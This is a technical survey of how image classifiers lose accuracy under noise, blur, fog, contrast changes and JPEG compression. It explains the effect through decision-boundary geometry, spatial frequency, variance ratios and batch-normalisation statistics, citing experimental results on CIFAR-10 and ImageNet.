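The link did not hold for a network trained adversarially on MNIST digits. It withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 it got only 78.2% of images right, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. It had apparently learned to turn each pixel black or white by comparing it with a threshold. Small changes then have no effect unless they push a pixel across the threshold, so the network's response is far from linear.

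### Later evidence on noise and adversarial examples

Random noise is a poor way to find adversarial errors, even those very close to the original image. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) explained theoretically why simple classifiers in high dimensions are more robust to random noise than to adversarial perturbations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that in linear regression with many dimensions, requiring robustness to random perturbations reduces accuracy very little. The loss of accuracy from requiring adversarial robustness doesn't vanish in the same way.

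Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, measured the gap on CIFAR-10. They trained networks to tell two classes apart and found an adversarial perturbation that caused an error for about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images, up to a fixed multiple of the length of the adversarial one. The table gives the share of these images for which at least one random perturbation caused an error.

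| Maximum length, relative to the adversarial perturbation | Images with at least one random error |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 40.57% |

Sutton and colleagues present this as evidence that random noise rarely triggers adversarial errors, and a single random perturbation usually fails. But if the boundary were flat, random errors would be much rarer still. With perturbations up to ten times as long, the boundary would be about 5.5 standard deviations away, and 2,000 attempts would find an error for only about 3 images in 100,000. The attack may have missed closer errors, and a boundary at about 60% of the measured distance would explain the last row. Or the boundaries may bend toward the images. The result supports the general explanation but not the exact formula.

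The evidence on noise training is mixed too. Sutton and colleagues found that it did little to reduce the share of images with an adversarial error and lowered accuracy considerably. That share can stay high even if the errors move somewhat farther away, so their result doesn't necessarily conflict with the increase in distance that Ford and colleagues found. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found a larger benefit on an artificial visual task with a known true boundary between the classes. Ordinary test errors lay close to that boundary, while adversarial errors lay almost everywhere. Restricting the attack to realistic images removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. The remaining errors were mostly close to the true boundary.

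*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) provides more support. It added noise to a network's internal activations, with the same correlations as the network's responses to altered images. Correlations taken from responses to images with Gaussian noise protected against attacks about as well as correlations taken from responses to the attacks themselves. Correlations from other image changes protected less well. Protection against one corruption mostly didn't carry over to another, so attacks seem to be more closely linked to noise than to corruptions in general.

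### How filters pass noise on

The rule for weighted sums also describes what a network's first layer does to noise. If a linear filter has weights a(1), a(2) and so on, the noise in its output has variance

σ² × [a(1)² + a(2)² + …]

which is σ² times the squared norm of the filter. A filter that averages nine pixels has nine weights of 1/9, so the variance is σ²/9 and the standard deviation falls to a third of σ. A filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour has weights of +1 and −1, which raise the standard deviation to 1.41σ. In a smooth part of the image, the averaging filter keeps the original brightness and the subtracting filter gives almost nothing, so noise can easily swamp the second.

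The difference between two logits is also a weighted sum of the pixels, as long as the network behaves linearly around the image. Let m be this difference on the clean image and g its list of weights. The noise in the difference has standard deviation σ‖g‖, so the error is Φ(−m/(σ‖g‖)). This is the flat-boundary formula again, with d = m/‖g‖. Increasing the difference or making it less sensitive to the pixels can therefore make the network more robust to noise.

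For a whole layer with weight matrix M, the expected squared length of the output noise is σ²‖M‖², where ‖M‖² is the sum of all the squared weights. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, compare this with the length of the signal. Suppose a layer triples the first of two features and leaves the second unchanged. The input noise has an expected squared length of 2σ² and the output noise 10σ². If the signal is 1 in the first feature and 0 in the second, its squared length grows from 1 to 9, so the noise relative to the signal falls from 2σ² to about 1.1σ². If the signal is in the second feature instead, its length stays at 1 and the relative noise grows to 10σ². A layer can therefore amplify noise and still reduce it relative to the signal, provided it amplifies the signal more.

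Arora and colleagues added Gaussian noise to one layer at a time in a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. The noise had 10% of the length of that layer's input, and the relative change it caused shrank rapidly through the later layers. But the noise in CIFAR-10-C is stronger. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so after the usual centring and scaling, Gaussian noise has about 16% of the length of a typical image at severity 1 and 40% at severity 5. Even a small relative change can cause an error if it points toward a decision boundary.

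*Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026) reports that, in small trained networks, noise in the first hidden layer lowered accuracy more than noise in the last. This does not necessarily contradict the damping that Arora and colleagues found in VGG-19, because they scaled the noise to each layer's input and measured the change in the activations rather than accuracy.

*Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical analysis of rounding errors, assumes that a relative disturbance has the same effect on the logits whichever hidden layer it enters. The measurements on VGG-19 don't fit this assumption well, so probably no single rule holds for all networks.

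Damping also depends on whether the noise is independent. *Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks* (2025) describes noise added to the 3,380 outputs of a convolutional stage and predicts the variance of the network's final outputs from the weights connecting the two. If all those weights were equal, independent noise would largely cancel, and noise identical in every unit would produce an output standard deviation 58 times as large as independent noise would. An adversarial perturbation similarly concentrates on the directions to which the network is most sensitive. *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (2019) reports that networks amplified such perturbations from layer to layer, even after a denoising step had made them smaller.

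### Errors that need another cause

With two classes and a flat boundary, the error rate on noisy copies of an initially correct image never exceeds 50%. As σ grows, d/σ approaches zero and the copies divide almost equally between the two sides of the boundary. For the same reason, strong noise moves almost half the copies of an initially misclassified image to the correct side.

With ten classes, the error can exceed 50% even when the boundaries are flat, because noise can carry the image across any of several boundaries. The 60% error that Zhang and colleagues measured for a CLIP-based classifier under severity 5 noise therefore doesn't rule out flat boundaries. Han and colleagues derived the exact error for any number of flat boundaries and showed that it depends on the angles between them as well as their distances from the image. For an image one standard deviation of the noise from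 each of two boundaries, the error is 29% if the boundaries are at right angles and 32% if they lie on opposite sides of the image. In the networks they tested, the boundaries were far from perpendicular.

Even with ten classes, flat boundaries can't put more than half of an image's noisy copies in any one wrong class, because a copy must cross the boundary between that class and the original, which happens less than half the time. The flat-boundary model also has no single wrong class where images of every kind tend to land. Each image tends to cross into the nearest class, and if two classes are equally far from their shared boundary, equal numbers of images cross in each direction. A linear classifier with unequal weight vectors can favour one class under very strong noise, but it still can't assign more than half of the images from other classes to it. If a network assigns most noisy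 images of nearly every class to the same label, something must be moving them in a consistent direction.

Noise can cause far more errors when the boundary is curved than when it is flat. Suppose the boundary 0.23 from an image is part of a huge sphere with the image inside it. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves the image about 5.54 sideways, where the curved boundary is closer. If the sphere's radius is 66, the typical noisy copy lands right on the boundary and the error is 50%, compared with 1% for a flat boundary. If the radius is 33, the error is 99%. A radius of 66 is larger than the distance between an all-black and an all-white image, so the boundary would look flat in almost any two-dimensional picture. The effect is this large only if the boundary curves in all 3,072 directions.

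Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the boundary is roughly √n times as far away along a random direction as the nearest error, where n is the number of dimensions. For a single random direction in CIFAR-10, their proof requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be more than 15,000 times the distance to the boundary. To test this on real networks, they searched for the nearest error within a random subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions, where it should be ten times as far away as in the full space. On average it was 10% farther than predicted for a small CIFAR-10 network and 4% farther for a VGG-19 on ImageNet. Boundaries between two classes looked nearly flat, with sharp bends only where several classes met. These bends are another reason to expect the flat-boundary model to fail under strong noise, when an image can reach more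 than one boundary.

The noise can also have a consistent direction, because clipping lets it only brighten black pixels and only darken white ones. At severity 5, it brightens a black pixel by 0.04 on average. An all-black image would move about 2.2 in the same direction every time, almost ten times the distance to the boundary in the 1% example. ReLU layers inside the network, which set negative values to zero, similarly turn noise into a shift of the mean.

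When noise isn't independent from pixel to pixel, the movement toward the boundary depends on the noise's standard deviation in the direction u rather than on σ. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the analysis to Gaussian noise with any pattern of correlation. If the noise adds the same random amount to all 3,072 values, its standard deviation in the direction u can range from zero to 55 times that of a single value, depending on u.

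JPEG compression can introduce such dependence. Ford and colleagues tested an Inception v3 trained with Gaussian noise on the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. It got 57% of the images right when they added the noise directly, but only 10% when they used the benchmark's compressed files, which look almost the same. The accuracy of the network trained on clean images fell much less, from 40.3% to 36.6% averaged over the five severities. The noise-trained network had probably adapted specifically to independent noise.

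The formula doesn't apply to corruptions without a random part. Reducing the contrast moves a given image to the same place every time, so chance plays no part in whether it crosses the boundary. Blur and fog change neighbouring pixels together, and the damage depends on how those changes line up with the patterns the network uses.

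## Why noise, blur and fog do different damage

The damage a corruption does depends partly on the scale of the patterns it changes. Noise obscures fine patterns, fog mostly changes coarse ones, and a network can depend on one kind more than the other. This explains why training on noisy images tends to make a network worse in fog, but it doesn't explain the effects of glass blur, JPEG compression and contrast changes nearly as well.

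### Spatial frequency

Each row of a CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 pixels. If the brightness rises and falls once across a row, as it might for a pale ship on a dark sea, the pattern has a spatial frequency of 1. If light and dark pixels alternate, as they nearly do in fur or grass, the frequency is 16, the highest that 32 pixels can hold. The Fourier transform represents any image as a sum of such waves with different frequencies and directions. The power of a wave is the square of its amplitude.

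Natural images hold most of their power at low frequencies. Mao and Li (2026), in *Flicker-DDPM*, averaged the spectrum of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and found that the power at frequency k falls roughly as

P(k) ∝ k^(−2.70)

so a wave of frequency 16 has about 1,800 times less power than a wave of frequency 1. White noise, which includes the benchmark's Gaussian noise before clipping, has the same power at every frequency.

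Suppose an image's pixels have a standard deviation of 0.2. With Mao and Li's exponent, the image has about 390 times the power of severity 5 noise at frequency 1, about the same power at frequency 9, and a fifth of the power at frequency 16. Around three quarters of the waves in a 32 × 32 image have a frequency above 9, so the noise is stronger than the image in most of them. At severity 1, the noise becomes stronger than the image only above a frequency of about 18, which only the finest diagonal patterns reach.

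### The spectra of the corruptions

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, subtracted each clean CIFAR-10 image from its corrupted copy and calculated the average spectrum of the differences. Noise gave a flat spectrum. Many of the blurs mainly changed high frequencies, because they smooth away fine detail, while fog and contrast mainly changed low frequencies. "High-frequency" here means that the corruption has a larger share of its power at high frequencies than natural images do.

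They then measured a network's sensitivity to different frequencies by adding a single wave to every test image and recording the error. Repeating this for every wave gave a map of error by frequency and direction. Each wave had an L2 norm of 4 in each colour channel and changed pixel values by at most about 0.18. A WideResNet-28-10 with ordinary training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies.

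Adding a single wave to an image can do far more harm than adding random noise of the same size. Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, used waves with an L2 norm of 1 per channel, which is smaller than the benchmark's mildest Gaussian noise. An ordinary network's error rose from 5.7% on clean images to 24% on average over all the waves, and to 83% for the worst one. Random noise spreads its power over about a thousand waves in each channel, so little of it falls on the most harmful one.

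Sensitivity to fine detail also varies between networks. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) fine-tuned CLIP models and gradually replaced one frequency band of an image with the same band from an image of another class. They measured sensitivity as the change in the logits per unit of pixel distance. For a ResNet-50 version, sensitivity was 3.28 in the low band and 2.06 in the high band. For a vision transformer, it was 2.64 and 0.83. The transformer's lower sensitivity to fine detail would help explain why noise did less damage to Otake and colleagues' transformer than to their ResNet-50, although those two networks also differed in pretraining. Networks of the same family can differ too. A ResNet-101 version of CLIP was more sensitive to the high band (7.45) than to the low band (4.24).

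### The trade-off between noise and fog

Ford and colleagues found that training on noise and adversarial training both made networks worse on fog and contrast. Yin and colleagues tested whether frequency explains this. They trained an ordinary network, one on images with Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.1, and one on adversarial perturbations. Two more networks were trained and tested on images passed through a fixed filter. One used a low-pass filter that kept only the lowest frequencies, about a fifth of all waves, and the other used a high-pass filter that removed only the very lowest. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities.

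| Images | Ordinary | Noise-trained | Adversarially trained | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 53.7 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 60.0 | 36.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 89.3 | 64.5 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.7 | 83.6 | 90.6 | 74.9 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 86.1 | 72.1 |
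| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 87.7 | 47.4 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 91.6 | 62.3 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 90.8 | 85.4 | 84.1 | 64.0 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 78.1 |

Noise training raised accuracy on shot noise by about 25 points but lowered it by 18 points on fog and 25 on contrast. The low-pass filter had a similar effect without noise training. The high-pass filter lowered accuracy on noise and blur far more than on fog. Yin and colleagues conclude that noise training and adversarial training make a network rely more on low frequencies, leaving it less sensitive to changes in fine detail but more sensitive to changes in coarse patterns.

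The maps of error by frequency support this. Both kinds of training greatly reduced errors from high-frequency waves and slightly increased errors from the lowest ones. When Yin and colleagues added noise that contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two networks.

Noise training had more mixed effects on blur. It helped a great deal with glass blur and somewhat with Gaussian blur, but slightly lowered accuracy on defocus and motion blur. The low-pass filter helped with all four, since a network that never receives fine detail is affected little when blur removes it. But the filter raised accuracy on noise by only 6 or 7 points, even though it removes nearly four fifths of the power of white noise. The network was still sensitive to the remaining low-frequency noise.

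Later methods show a similar trade-off. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) penalised differences between neighbouring activations in a network's first layer, so that fine patterns produced weaker responses. On 100 ImageNet classes, this lowered the average error on corrupted images from 40.9% to 35.9%, but it raised the error on clean images from 11.8% to 14.8% and made the network worse at handling changes in brightness and contrast, and fog. One training method compared in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) raised accuracy on noisy images by an average of 14 points but lowered it on foggy images from 70.8% to 64.9%.

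The trade-off is avoidable, though. Yin and colleagues also tested AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations tuned for accuracy on clean images. They removed its brightness and contrast operations because the benchmark tests those. Accuracy still rose to 95% on fog and contrast and to 86% on impulse noise, and fell only on pixelation. Soklaski and colleagues added random waves of all frequencies to AugMix. This reduced the average error on CIFAR-10-C from 10.9% to 9.9%, compared with 27.0% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100-C at the highest severity, accuracy improved by more than ten points on several noise and digital corruptions, and got noticeably worse only on contrast and impulse noise.

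### Directions in which the training images hardly vary

Knowing which frequencies a corruption changes doesn't explain why a network is so sensitive to fine detail when its training images contain very little of it. In *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024) analysed this sensitivity in linear models, which predict a number from a weighted sum of the pixels.

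Suppose the training labels contain random errors. Fitting the data keeps a weight close to its correct value when the training images vary a lot in that weight's direction, because a wrong weight would cause large mistakes on them. If the images hardly vary in that direction, even a large error in the weight causes almost no mistakes, so the label errors can push the weight far off. This does little harm on clean test images, which hardly vary in that direction either. But if a corruption adds variation there, the wrong weight causes wrong predictions.

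The arithmetic is simplest when there are many more training images than weights. Let λ(i) be the variance of the training images in direction i, λ̃(i) the variance of the test images in the same direction, n the number of training images, and v the variance of the label errors. The fitted weight in direction i then has a variance of about v/(nλ(i)). Multiplying by the test variance gives the squared error that this direction adds to the prediction:

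error from direction i ≈ (v/n) × λ̃(i)/λ(i)

If two directions have training variances of 1 and 0.0025, with n = 100 and v = 1, the fitted weights are typically off by 0.1 in the first direction and by 2 in the second. The table shows the effects of three changes to the test images.

| Test images | Variance in direction 1 | Variance in direction 2 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0200 |
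| White noise adds 0.01 to each | 1.01 | 0.0125 | 0.0601 |
| Coarse change adds 0.02 to direction 1 | 1.02 | 0.0025 | 0.0202 |
| Blur removes direction 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.0100 |

The noise and the coarse change add the same total variance, but the noise triples the error and the coarse change raises it by 1%. Blur halves the error because it removes the direction with the badly fitted weight.

The model that Mallinar and colleagues studied has more weights than training images, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the training labels exactly. The minimum-norm interpolator is the set with the smallest sum of squares. Its error from mistakes in the labels, divided by v, is V. With high probability,

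V ≤ C × [ (1/n) Σ λ̃(i)/λ(i) + n Σ λ̃(i)λ(i) / (Σ λ(i))² ]

where C is a constant. The first sum runs over the k directions with the most variance, and the other two run over all the remaining, weaker directions. In words, each strong direction contributes its ratio of test variance to training variance, as in the simple case. Each weak direction also contributes in proportion to that ratio, because λ̃λ is the ratio times λ². The total from the weak directions shrinks when there are many of them with similar variance, because the label errors then spread over many small weights. The theorem requires enough of these weak directions, and assumes that the corruption changes the variance along each direction without rotating the directions.

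For photographs, the directions are close to the waves of the Fourier transform. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) notes that the relationship between neighbouring pixels hardly depends on their position in the image. If it didn't depend on position at all, the waves would be exactly the directions along which images vary independently. White noise changes the ratio to 1 + σ²/λ(i). With the spectrum from the earlier example, severity 5 noise gives a ratio of 1.003 at frequency 1 and 5.6 at frequency 16.

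### Dogs and trucks

Mallinar and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10 images of dogs and trucks. They fitted the minimum-norm model to 500, 1,000 or 2,000 training images, always fewer than the model's 3,072 weights. They then tested it on images with the benchmark's Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. Blur lowered the variance of the test images and noise raised it in the weak directions. As predicted, the model was more accurate on blurred images than on clean ones and less accurate on noisy ones.

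With 2,000 training images and correct labels, the model's excess error at severity 3 was 30% on blurred images and 47% on noisy ones. Random guessing between two classes gives 50%. With 500 training images, the figures were 25% and 31%. More data made this model worse because fitting the training images exactly requires increasingly large weights as the number of images approaches the number of weights. Once there were more images than weights, more data helped again.

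Other test images were both blurred and noisy, with less variance than clean images in the strong directions and more in the weak ones. The theory predicts that the blur matters more when training images are few relative to the number of weak directions, and the noise matters more otherwise. As predicted, the model did better on these images than on clean ones when it had few training images, and worse when it had more.

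Blur stopped helping when Mallinar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on all ten classes and all 50,000 images. Both blur and noise raised the error, and noise raised it more. They randomly changed between 10% and 90% of the labels, trained the network until it fitted them, and left out cropping, mirroring and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The result therefore does not directly measure how a normally trained classifier behaves, but the ordinary networks in the other studies also lose accuracy under blur.

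Mallinar and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of training images relative to the number of input values, not the number of weights in the network. On artificial data, small dense networks behaved like the linear model when there were 200 training examples with 2,000 dimensions each. With 20 dimensions they didn't, however wide they were. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so it resembles the second case. The variance-ratio argument therefore helps explain why noise does more damage than blur, but its prediction that blur can be beneficial doesn't hold for ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers.

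Blur also removes information, which the table above leaves out. If the correct weight in direction 2 is θ, removing that direction adds 0.0025θ² to the squared error and takes away 0.01, so blur helps only if θ is between −2 and 2. A network trained on many images has presumably learned to use fine detail correctly, so blur removes more useful information and corrects less error.

### Removing a cue and adding a false one

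Yin and colleagues' analysis classes both noise and blur as high-frequency corruptions because both mainly change an image's fine detail. But blur removes detail, while noise adds detail unrelated to the object. A network can often classify a blurred image from the cues that remain, whereas the false cues in a noisy image can outweigh the correct ones.

The ordinary network classified 84.6% of images correctly under defocus blur but only 56.8% under glass blur. Both smooth the image, but glass blur also swaps nearby pixels at random, which leaves ragged edges in the wrong places. Glass blur lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 40 points and that of the network behind the low-pass filter by only 5. The coarse patterns in these images are therefore mostly intact, and the damage comes from what glass blur does to finer ones. If it only removed them, it should do about as much harm as other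 blurs, so the false edges are the most likely reason it does more.

JPEG compression discards fine detail and changes the pixels very little, yet it lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 16 points. Noise training recovered 11 of those points, and the low-pass filter only 4. JPEG also adds faint patterns, such as visible edges between the blocks it compresses separately. A network trained to ignore small random patterns would probably ignore many of these too, whereas a low-pass filter lets the coarser ones through.

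Robert Geirhos and co-workers proposed that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture more than shape, after testing them on images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. The networks mostly classified these images by texture, while people mostly classified them by shape. Many researchers have used this result to explain poor robustness, because noise and weather easily change texture.

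In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) objected that the test adds a false texture, often across the whole background, and doesn't measure how much a network needs the real one. They suppressed one cue at a time instead. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained each time.

| Cue suppressed | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | People |
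|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 80% | 87% | 98% |
| Global shape | 83% | 94% | 97% |
| Local shape | 28% | 62% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. However, by their own measure, their smoothing filter left about half of the fine detail, so the table may understate how much the networks need texture. To suppress local shape, they cut the image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. This creates false edges between the pieces, which may cause part of the large drop in accuracy. Their result doesn't contradict the earlier one, because a network could keep most of its accuracy without texture and still choose the wrong class when the texture is false. For noise robustness, the response to false texture is probably more relevant than the response to missing texture.

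A classifier's bias toward texture or certain frequencies is unlikely to explain robustness in general. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) cites large-scale tests by Paul Gavrikov and Janis Keuper in which several such assumptions did not hold. Soklaski and colleagues ask whether resistance to single waves in one frequency band reliably predicts resistance to corruptions made of those waves.

### Fog and contrast

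Yin and colleagues found that training a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the benchmark's fog, made it much worse at classifying foggy images. If training on high-frequency noise protects a network against high-frequency corruptions, training on this low-frequency noise should have protected it against fog.

| Fog severity | Ordinary training | Trained on fog noise |
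|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 90.7% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 74.3% | 46.3% |

The training did make the network more resistant to single low-frequency waves, but that resistance didn't carry over to the corruption. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, because images have little power there, but can't ignore low ones without losing much of the image. Fog also lowers the contrast of the object behind it, and noise added to a clean image doesn't imitate that.

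Saikia and colleagues had more success with a different low-frequency change, altering the contrast. A network they fine-tuned on these images improved on fog, frost, brightness and some kinds of noise with no loss on clean images, but it got worse on blur. Changing the contrast keeps the shapes in the image intact, while fog noise covers them with random blotches, so how a corruption is arranged in the image matters as well as its frequency.

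The damage from fog also depends on what the network learned to use in its training images. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and on datasets in which texture defines the classes, such as tissue samples, textiles and types of ground. They removed one frequency component at a time from the test images and measured how much accuracy fell. The CIFAR-10 network used a range of components in the lower half of the spectrum. The texture networks depended mostly on a few of the very lowest components, such as background shading, even though the finer patterns were more informative.

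Fog at severity 1 barely affected the CIFAR-10 network but lowered the accuracy of texture networks by up to 70%. Gaussian blur had little effect on the texture networks. When Şirin and colleagues removed the lowest frequencies from both the training and the test images, accuracy in fog improved by up to 40%. Fog is thus a mild corruption for CIFAR-10 partly because CIFAR-10 classifiers don't depend on a few very coarse patterns. The variance ratio alone doesn't account for this, because fog can greatly lower accuracy by changing images in a direction where they already vary a lot, if the network gives that direction too much weight.

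Contrast fits the frequency account least well. If the corruption keeps a fraction c of each pixel's difference from the image's mean colour m, the change to the image x is

C(x) − x = −(1 − c)(x − m)

Lowering an image's contrast weakens fine and coarse patterns by the same factor. This is equivalent to adding a faded negative of the image, so the change has the same distribution over frequencies as the image. Lower contrast counts as a low-frequency corruption only because photographs have most of their power at low frequencies.

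At severity 5, c is 0.15, so the test variance falls to about 2% of the training variance in every direction except overall colour. By the variance-ratio argument, this should reduce the error, but Patel and colleagues' ResNet-18 lost an average of 22 points over the five severities of contrast reduction. The theorem assumes that the correct output changes along with the image, but the correct label for a picture of a dog stays the same when the picture is faded.

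Suppose a linear model gives dogs outputs near 0 and trucks outputs near 1, with the boundary at 0.5. It gives a plain image of the same mean colour an output of 0.6. Reducing the contrast to 15% moves a dog's output from 0.2 to 0.6 + 0.15 × (0.2 − 0.6) = 0.54, so the model labels the dog a truck. A truck's output moves from 0.9 to 0.645. The dog's output is still lower than the truck's, but both are now above the boundary.

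## How corruption shifts activation statistics inside the network

Lowering the contrast of every test image shrinks the differences between a network's internal responses. In principle, the network could undo much of this by scaling the responses back up. Most convolutional classifiers have batch normalisation layers that rescale responses, but at test time these layers use fixed means and variances from the clean training images, which are wrong for corrupted images. Recomputing them from the corrupted images requires no labels and no change to the weights. On CIFAR-10-C, this recovers half or more of the lost accuracy in some networks and much less in others. On ImageNet-C, it recovers about a third for a standard ResNet-50.

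### Batch normalisation in training and at test time

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015 to make deep networks train faster. The layer treats each channel (the map of responses from one filter) separately, and turns a response x into

y = γ (x − μ) / √(v + ε) + β

where μ and v are the channel's mean and variance. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β in training, and ε is a small constant, often 0.001, that prevents division by zero. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the responses leave the layer with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

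During training, the layer computes μ and v for each channel over all images and map positions in the current batch. A batch of 128 images with maps of 32 × 32 responses gives 131,072 values per channel. The layer also keeps a running average of each. At test time it uses these stored averages, so the prediction for an image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

Suppose a corruption changes every response in a channel from x to ax + b, with a above zero. The mean is now aμ + b and the variance a²v, but the layer still subtracts μ and divides by √v. Its output then has the wrong mean and the wrong scale for the next layer's weights. With the new mean and variance, and leaving out ε, the result is

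(ax + b − aμ − b) / (a√v) = (x − μ) / √v

which is the clean value. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, describe this as the best case for re-estimating the statistics, because a and b are the same for every image and every position. They give the example of images that all become greener. If green counts as evidence for "frog", a slightly green image should no longer count as evidence, and subtracting the new mean has this effect.

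### How noise with zero mean produces a shift

A convolution is a weighted sum of its inputs, so its response to unclipped noise averages zero. The ReLU after it sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones. When a response is near zero, the ReLU therefore cuts off noise that lowers it but lets through noise that raises it.

Take a unit whose clean response is exactly 0, the threshold, and add noise with standard deviation s. The average output is

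∫ x · exp(−x²/2s²) / (s√(2π)) dx, from 0 to infinity, = s/√(2π) ≈ 0.40s

Without noise the output was 0, so the noise has shifted the average by 0.40s. If the clean response is r, the average output is

r Φ(r/s) + s φ(r/s)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and φ is its density. Subtracting the clean output leaves a shift of 0.083s when r is one standard deviation from the threshold, on either side, and 0.008s when it is two. The shift is always upward, and units near the threshold contribute most of it.

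The next layer adds up many such outputs. Suppose one of its filters combines 30 units at the threshold, 20 with a weight of +0.25 and 10 with a weight of −0.25, and s is 1. The shifts add up to (20 − 10) × 0.25 × 0.40 = 1.0. The random variation in each output has a standard deviation of 0.58, which combines across the 30 units to 0.58 × 0.25 × √30 = 0.80. The filter's response therefore rises by 1.0 on average and varies more, even though the original noise averaged zero.

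### One channel with stored and re-estimated statistics

Suppose this filter's responses go into a batch normalisation layer. On clean images they average 2.8 when the image contains a certain pattern and 1.2 when it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each group. If the groups are equally common, the overall mean is 2 and the overall standard deviation is √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1. The layer stores this overall mean and standard deviation.

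The noise adds 1.0 to both group means and raises the standard deviation within each group to √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1. The overall mean is now 3 and the overall standard deviation is 1.28. The table gives the responses after normalisation, with γ = 1 and β = 0. The error is the share of responses on the wrong side of zero, the threshold of the next ReLU.

| Images | Statistics | Mean with pattern | Mean without | Spread in each group | Error |
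|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Stored | +0.80 | −0.80 | 0.60 | 9.1% |
| Noisy | Stored | +1.80 | +0.20 | 1.00 | 30.8% |
| Noisy | Re-estimated | +0.62 | −0.62 | 0.78 | 21.2% |

With the stored statistics, 58% of the images without the pattern produce a positive response, so the next layer receives a false signal from them. Re-estimation centres the two groups around zero again. The error is still more than twice the error on clean images, because the groups now overlap more and no change of mean or scale can separate them. Dividing by 1.28 does not change this error, but it keeps the channel from counting for more than it did in training when a later layer adds it to others.

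### Replacing the statistics in trained networks

Researchers can test whether shifted statistics cause errors or only accompany them by changing just μ and v in a trained network. If accuracy rises, the wrong statistics caused part of the drop in accuracy.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues did this in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. Because a few images give an unreliable estimate, they mixed the stored statistics with those of n test images:

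mixed mean = N/(N + n) × stored mean + n/(N + n) × test mean

The variance follows the same rule. N is the number of images the stored statistics count as. With N = 16 and n = 8, for example, the stored values get two thirds of the weight, and with N = 0 they get none.

| Corrupted images used | ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| 1 | 71.4% |
| 8 | 65.0% |
| 50,000 | 62.2% |

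Re-estimation lowered mCE for all 25 architectures that Schneider and colleagues tested, typically by about 10 points. The improvement depended on the images sharing a corruption. When they shuffled all corruptions and severities together, re-estimation lowered ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. This is strong evidence that re-estimation works by removing a shift the images share.

In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) computed batch normalization statistics from one batch of each corruption and reused them for all later batches. The results were only slightly worse than with fresh statistics for every batch, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on which images are being classified. Re-estimating the statistics still improved calibration when a batch contained up to 19 corruptions, though the mixture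 made it less effective.

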